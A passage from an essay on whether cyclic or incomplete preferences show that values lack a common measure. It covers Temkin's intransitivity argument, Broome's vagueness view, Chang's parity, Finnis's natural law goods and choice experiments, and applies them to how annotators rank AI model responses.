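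This rule can produce a cycle even if the qualities have a common measure. In the earlier score tables, A's ratings for kindness, accuracy and brevity were 3, 1 and 2, B's were 2, 3 and 1, and C's were 1, 2 and 3. With equal weights, each response scores 6 in total. An annotator could therefore have an exact scale on which the responses tie, and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by counting the qualities on which each response rates higher instead of adding up the points.

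*Beyond Arrow* gives an example with real measurements, comparing GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 on accuracy, time taken and length of output for one set of logic questions. GPT-4 is more accurate than Qwen1.5 and writes less, Qwen1.5 is more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster, and GPT-3.5 is faster than GPT-4 and writes less. Preferring whichever model does better on most measures therefore produces a cycle. A developer who put a price on each error, second and byte could still rank the three models.

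People can also produce cycles by attending to different features in different pairs. Tversky thought that his gamblers did this. The gambles had an obvious common measure, the average payout (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning), which rose steadily from about $1.46 for the riskiest gamble to $1.83 for the safest. Some people's choices still formed cycles, which suggests that they didn't use this measure rather than that the gambles had no common measure.

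The table lists the main explanations of an individual cycle and whether each is compatible with a common measure.

| Explanation | What the person does | Could the values have a common measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Misapplies a fixed ranking | Yes |
| Changing weights | Ranks consistently at any one time, as the adviser does | Yes, with different exchange rates at different times |
| Different features in different pairs | Ignores some qualities in each comparison | Yes, but the person doesn't apply it |
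| Criteria as voters | Picks whatever is better on more qualities | Yes, but the person doesn't apply it |
| Equally good options | Picks arbitrarily | Yes |
| Incomparable options | Picks arbitrarily or falls back on a habit | No |
| Cyclic betterness | Judges every pair correctly | No |

Some of these explanations are also compatible with the lack of a common measure. Someone might count qualities because they don't know how to trade one off against another. The cycle alone wouldn't show whether the trade-off they avoided was difficult or impossible to calculate.

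### Whether betterness itself can be cyclic

The last row of the table is the most radical explanation. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" may itself be cyclic, in which case a person with circular preferences might be making no mistake. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* presents a version of Temkin's main example, which consists of four claims that seem plausible separately but can't all be true:

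1. A pain is better than one that is slightly milder but lasts sufficiently longer.
2. A series of such small steps leads from excruciating torture to a mosquito bite.
3. Many years with a mosquito bite would be better than a month of torture.
4. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

The first two claims imply that the month of torture is better than the next pain in the series, that pain is better than the one after it, and so on. The fourth claim then implies that the torture is better than the mosquito bite, which contradicts the third. Temkin thinks we should seriously consider giving up the fourth claim.

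If he is right, no single scale could give the better option the higher number in every pair. The person could still compare every pair, so the cycle would show that overall value has no common measure, but not that any options are incomparable.

Temkin's view has a serious problem when someone may choose freely from the whole series. If betterness is cyclic, every option is worse than some other option, so none is best. A person who concluded that it didn't matter which they chose might pick the torture. Temkin and Rachels reply to the money pump that a sensible person wouldn't keep acting on such preferences, but this doesn't explain what the person should choose here.

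*Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* proposes giving up the first claim instead. A person might be unable to rank some neighboring pains, such as years of bad flu and more years of migraine. There must be at least two such gaps, as there are in the triple of A, A+ and B. If the flu and the migraine were the only pair the person could not rank, transitivity across the other pairs around the circle would make the migraine better than the flu.

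Suppose a person's real preferences are transitive but incomplete, and they toss a fair coin whenever they can't rank a pair. Any cycle in their choices must include at least two coin tosses, so any particular cycle will appear in at most 25% of passes on average. An annotator with a settled cycle who slips on 10% of choices would repeat it in 73% of passes. A cycle that recurs this often is strong evidence against random picking, although a person who falls back on habit when they can't rank a pair could still produce it.

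A recurring cycle also isn't good evidence for Temkin's view, since someone who counts qualities would produce one too. A person's choices show what that person prefers, which may differ from what is better. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), a reply to Temkin, accepts that the beliefs in his examples conflict but finds that the examples, except one involving infinity, aren't sufficient reason to give up transitivity.

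### Vagueness and parity

Even when someone's judgments match the small-improvement pattern, the options may not be incomparable. John Broome thinks such cases are vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. As the legal career improves a little at a time, it goes from being worse than the musical career to being better. Suppose the two are incomparable over some range in between, and the upper edge of that range is vague. In borderline cases near that edge, it is false that the musical career is better, but not false that the legal career is better. Broome holds that the legal career is then better, which contradicts the assumption that the case is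 borderline. He concludes that there is no such range.

The argument depends on the principle in its second-to-last step, which Broome calls the collapsing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have offered counterexamples to this principle, and these weaken the argument. The simpler claim that many hard comparisons are vague doesn't depend on the principle.

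Chang proposes instead that the options are on a par, and so comparable. Her main example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor. Chang argues that a small change in one respect can't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable to Michelangelo. Critics can reply that many small steps can add up to a change that no single step seems to make, as when someone removes grains from a heap until no heap is left.

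Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds Chang's description of parity obscure and tries to define it using only "better than". He also draws out a testable consequence. Options on a par must be somewhat similar in value, so anything much better than one should also be better than the other. A small improvement to A may leave it on a par with B, but a large enough one should make A better than B. If no improvement would do so, the two are probably not on a par.

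Choices between A, A+ and B can't distinguish these views. Whether the responses are incomparable, on a par or a vague case, an annotator who has to choose may toss a coin, and the cycle will then appear 25% of the time. The difference matters because concluding that the comparison is vague is much weaker than concluding that the two values have no common measure. If the comparison is vague, one of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) holds, but it is indeterminate which one.

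### The natural law argument

John Finnis makes the best-known case for incommensurable values in the natural law tradition in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), and he doesn't use cycles to make it. He lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Each gives people a reason to act that doesn't depend on the others. Finnis compares adding up amounts of these goods to adding the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book.

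Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and Finnis developed the position in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (1987). They hold that the basic goods are incommensurable as reasons prior to choice, meaning that before a person chooses, no common measure shows which option contains more good. Part of their argument is that nobody would have a reason to choose an option if another offered everything good about it and more. People do face real choices between, say, study and friendship, so each must offer something that the other doesn't.

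This position doesn't predict cycles. Committing to a way of life gives a person priorities, and they may then choose consistently for decades. Whether someone's choices form cycles is therefore not evidence for or against the position. The argument is also about basic human goods, while annotators mostly judge qualities such as brevity and tone.

Real choices may not show that the options lack a common measure. James Griffin points out that giving something up can feel like an irreplaceable loss even when the comparison is easy. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis could answer that they are discussing reasons, not feelings. But the chocolate's taste is a reason to choose it, and that reason is compatible with a scale on which the vanilla scores higher. The example doesn't show that such a scale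 exists for life, knowledge and friendship.

### Testing for incomparability directly

Researchers can find out whether someone has incomplete preferences without waiting for a cycle, by offering a "no preference" option and then making small improvements to both responses. The table shows the expected answers from three annotators, where B+ is a slightly improved version of B.

| Annotator's view of A and B | A or B | A+ or A | A+ or B | B+ or A |
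|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | No preference | A+ | A+ | B+ |
| Incomparable, on a par or a vague case | No preference | A+ | No preference | No preference |
| Comparable, but too hard to tell apart | No preference | A+ | No preference | No preference |

The test can distinguish equally good responses from the rest, but it can't tell whether responses are incomparable or just hard to compare. Forced choices don't help much. Suppose an annotator has an exact scale, with A and B at 10 and A+ at 10.2, but reads the scores imprecisely. A+ is A with a spelling mistake corrected, so choosing it over A is easy. Against B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A+ only a 55% chance. The annotator then chooses A+ over A, A over B and B over A+ in 22.5% of passes, compared with 25% if both choices involving B were random. A researcher would need about 780 independent choices between A+ and B to have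 an 80% chance of telling 55% from 50%.

In their main experiments, Costa-Gomes and colleagues had 282 people choose from 26 sets of two to five headsets. Of these people, 128 had to choose every time. The other 154 could put off a choice, but if that choice later turned out to count, they paid £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other. About a third of the 154 put off at least one choice, and this third put off nearly half of their choices.

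People who could defer were more consistent in the choices they made. Of those who had to choose, 57% made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 71% of those who could defer (p = 0.018). Part of this gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices, which gives them fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same sets, and 9.8% of the simulated people who could defer looked consistent, compared with almost none of those who had to choose. Subtracting these percentages from the observed ones reduces the gap from 14 points to four.

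Forced choice seems to make people less consistent mainly when they have trouble deciding. Participants filled in a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Among the most indecisive third, 47% of those who had to choose were perfectly consistent, compared with 78% of those who could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%.

These results don't show that forced choice produces many cycles of three. Everyone who had a longer cycle had also directly reversed a choice between two headsets when the other headsets on offer changed. In a follow-up that used only pairs of lotteries, people who could defer were no more consistent overall than people who couldn't, although those who actually deferred were. Deferring also has other explanations. In the first headset experiment, participants could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid for information.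 In the second experiment, participants couldn't try them out, and they deferred about as often.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe an earlier design by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, in which participants could commit to a slightly improved lottery, commit to a slightly improved amount of cash, or wait a week and choose between the original versions. Someone who prefers waiting to both improved options gives up a sure gain to avoid deciding now. This is better evidence of an incomplete preference than a cycle is, because someone who was indifferent between the original versions would have no reason to give up the improvement. It isn't conclusive, since a person might wait because they expect to be surer of their preference in a week.

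Other people may like to leave a decision to chance. In an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl, participants chose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or let a random device choose. Half of them used the device more than once. In a later experiment, about half of the people who did this never agreed to pay a small amount for the device, which fits incomplete preferences, but about a third always did, which suggests that they enjoyed or valued the randomness. If half of a group used the device more than once and half of those people never paid for it, incomplete preferences would explain the choices of about a quarter of the group.

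*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let participants report a tie by selecting several options at once, and let some of them decline to choose. Stable preferences, possibly with ties or gaps, explained the behavior of nearly 60% of participants well. This figure includes people whose preferences had no gaps, so it doesn't measure how common incomparability is.

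A developer could adapt these methods by letting annotators skip a pair for slightly less pay and giving them separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot rank". The same annotators would later rejudge the pairs they couldn't rank, with one response improved at a time, first slightly and then more. If they still couldn't rank a pair after a small improvement to either response, that would be evidence that the responses were not equally good for them, whether or not their other answers contained a cycle.
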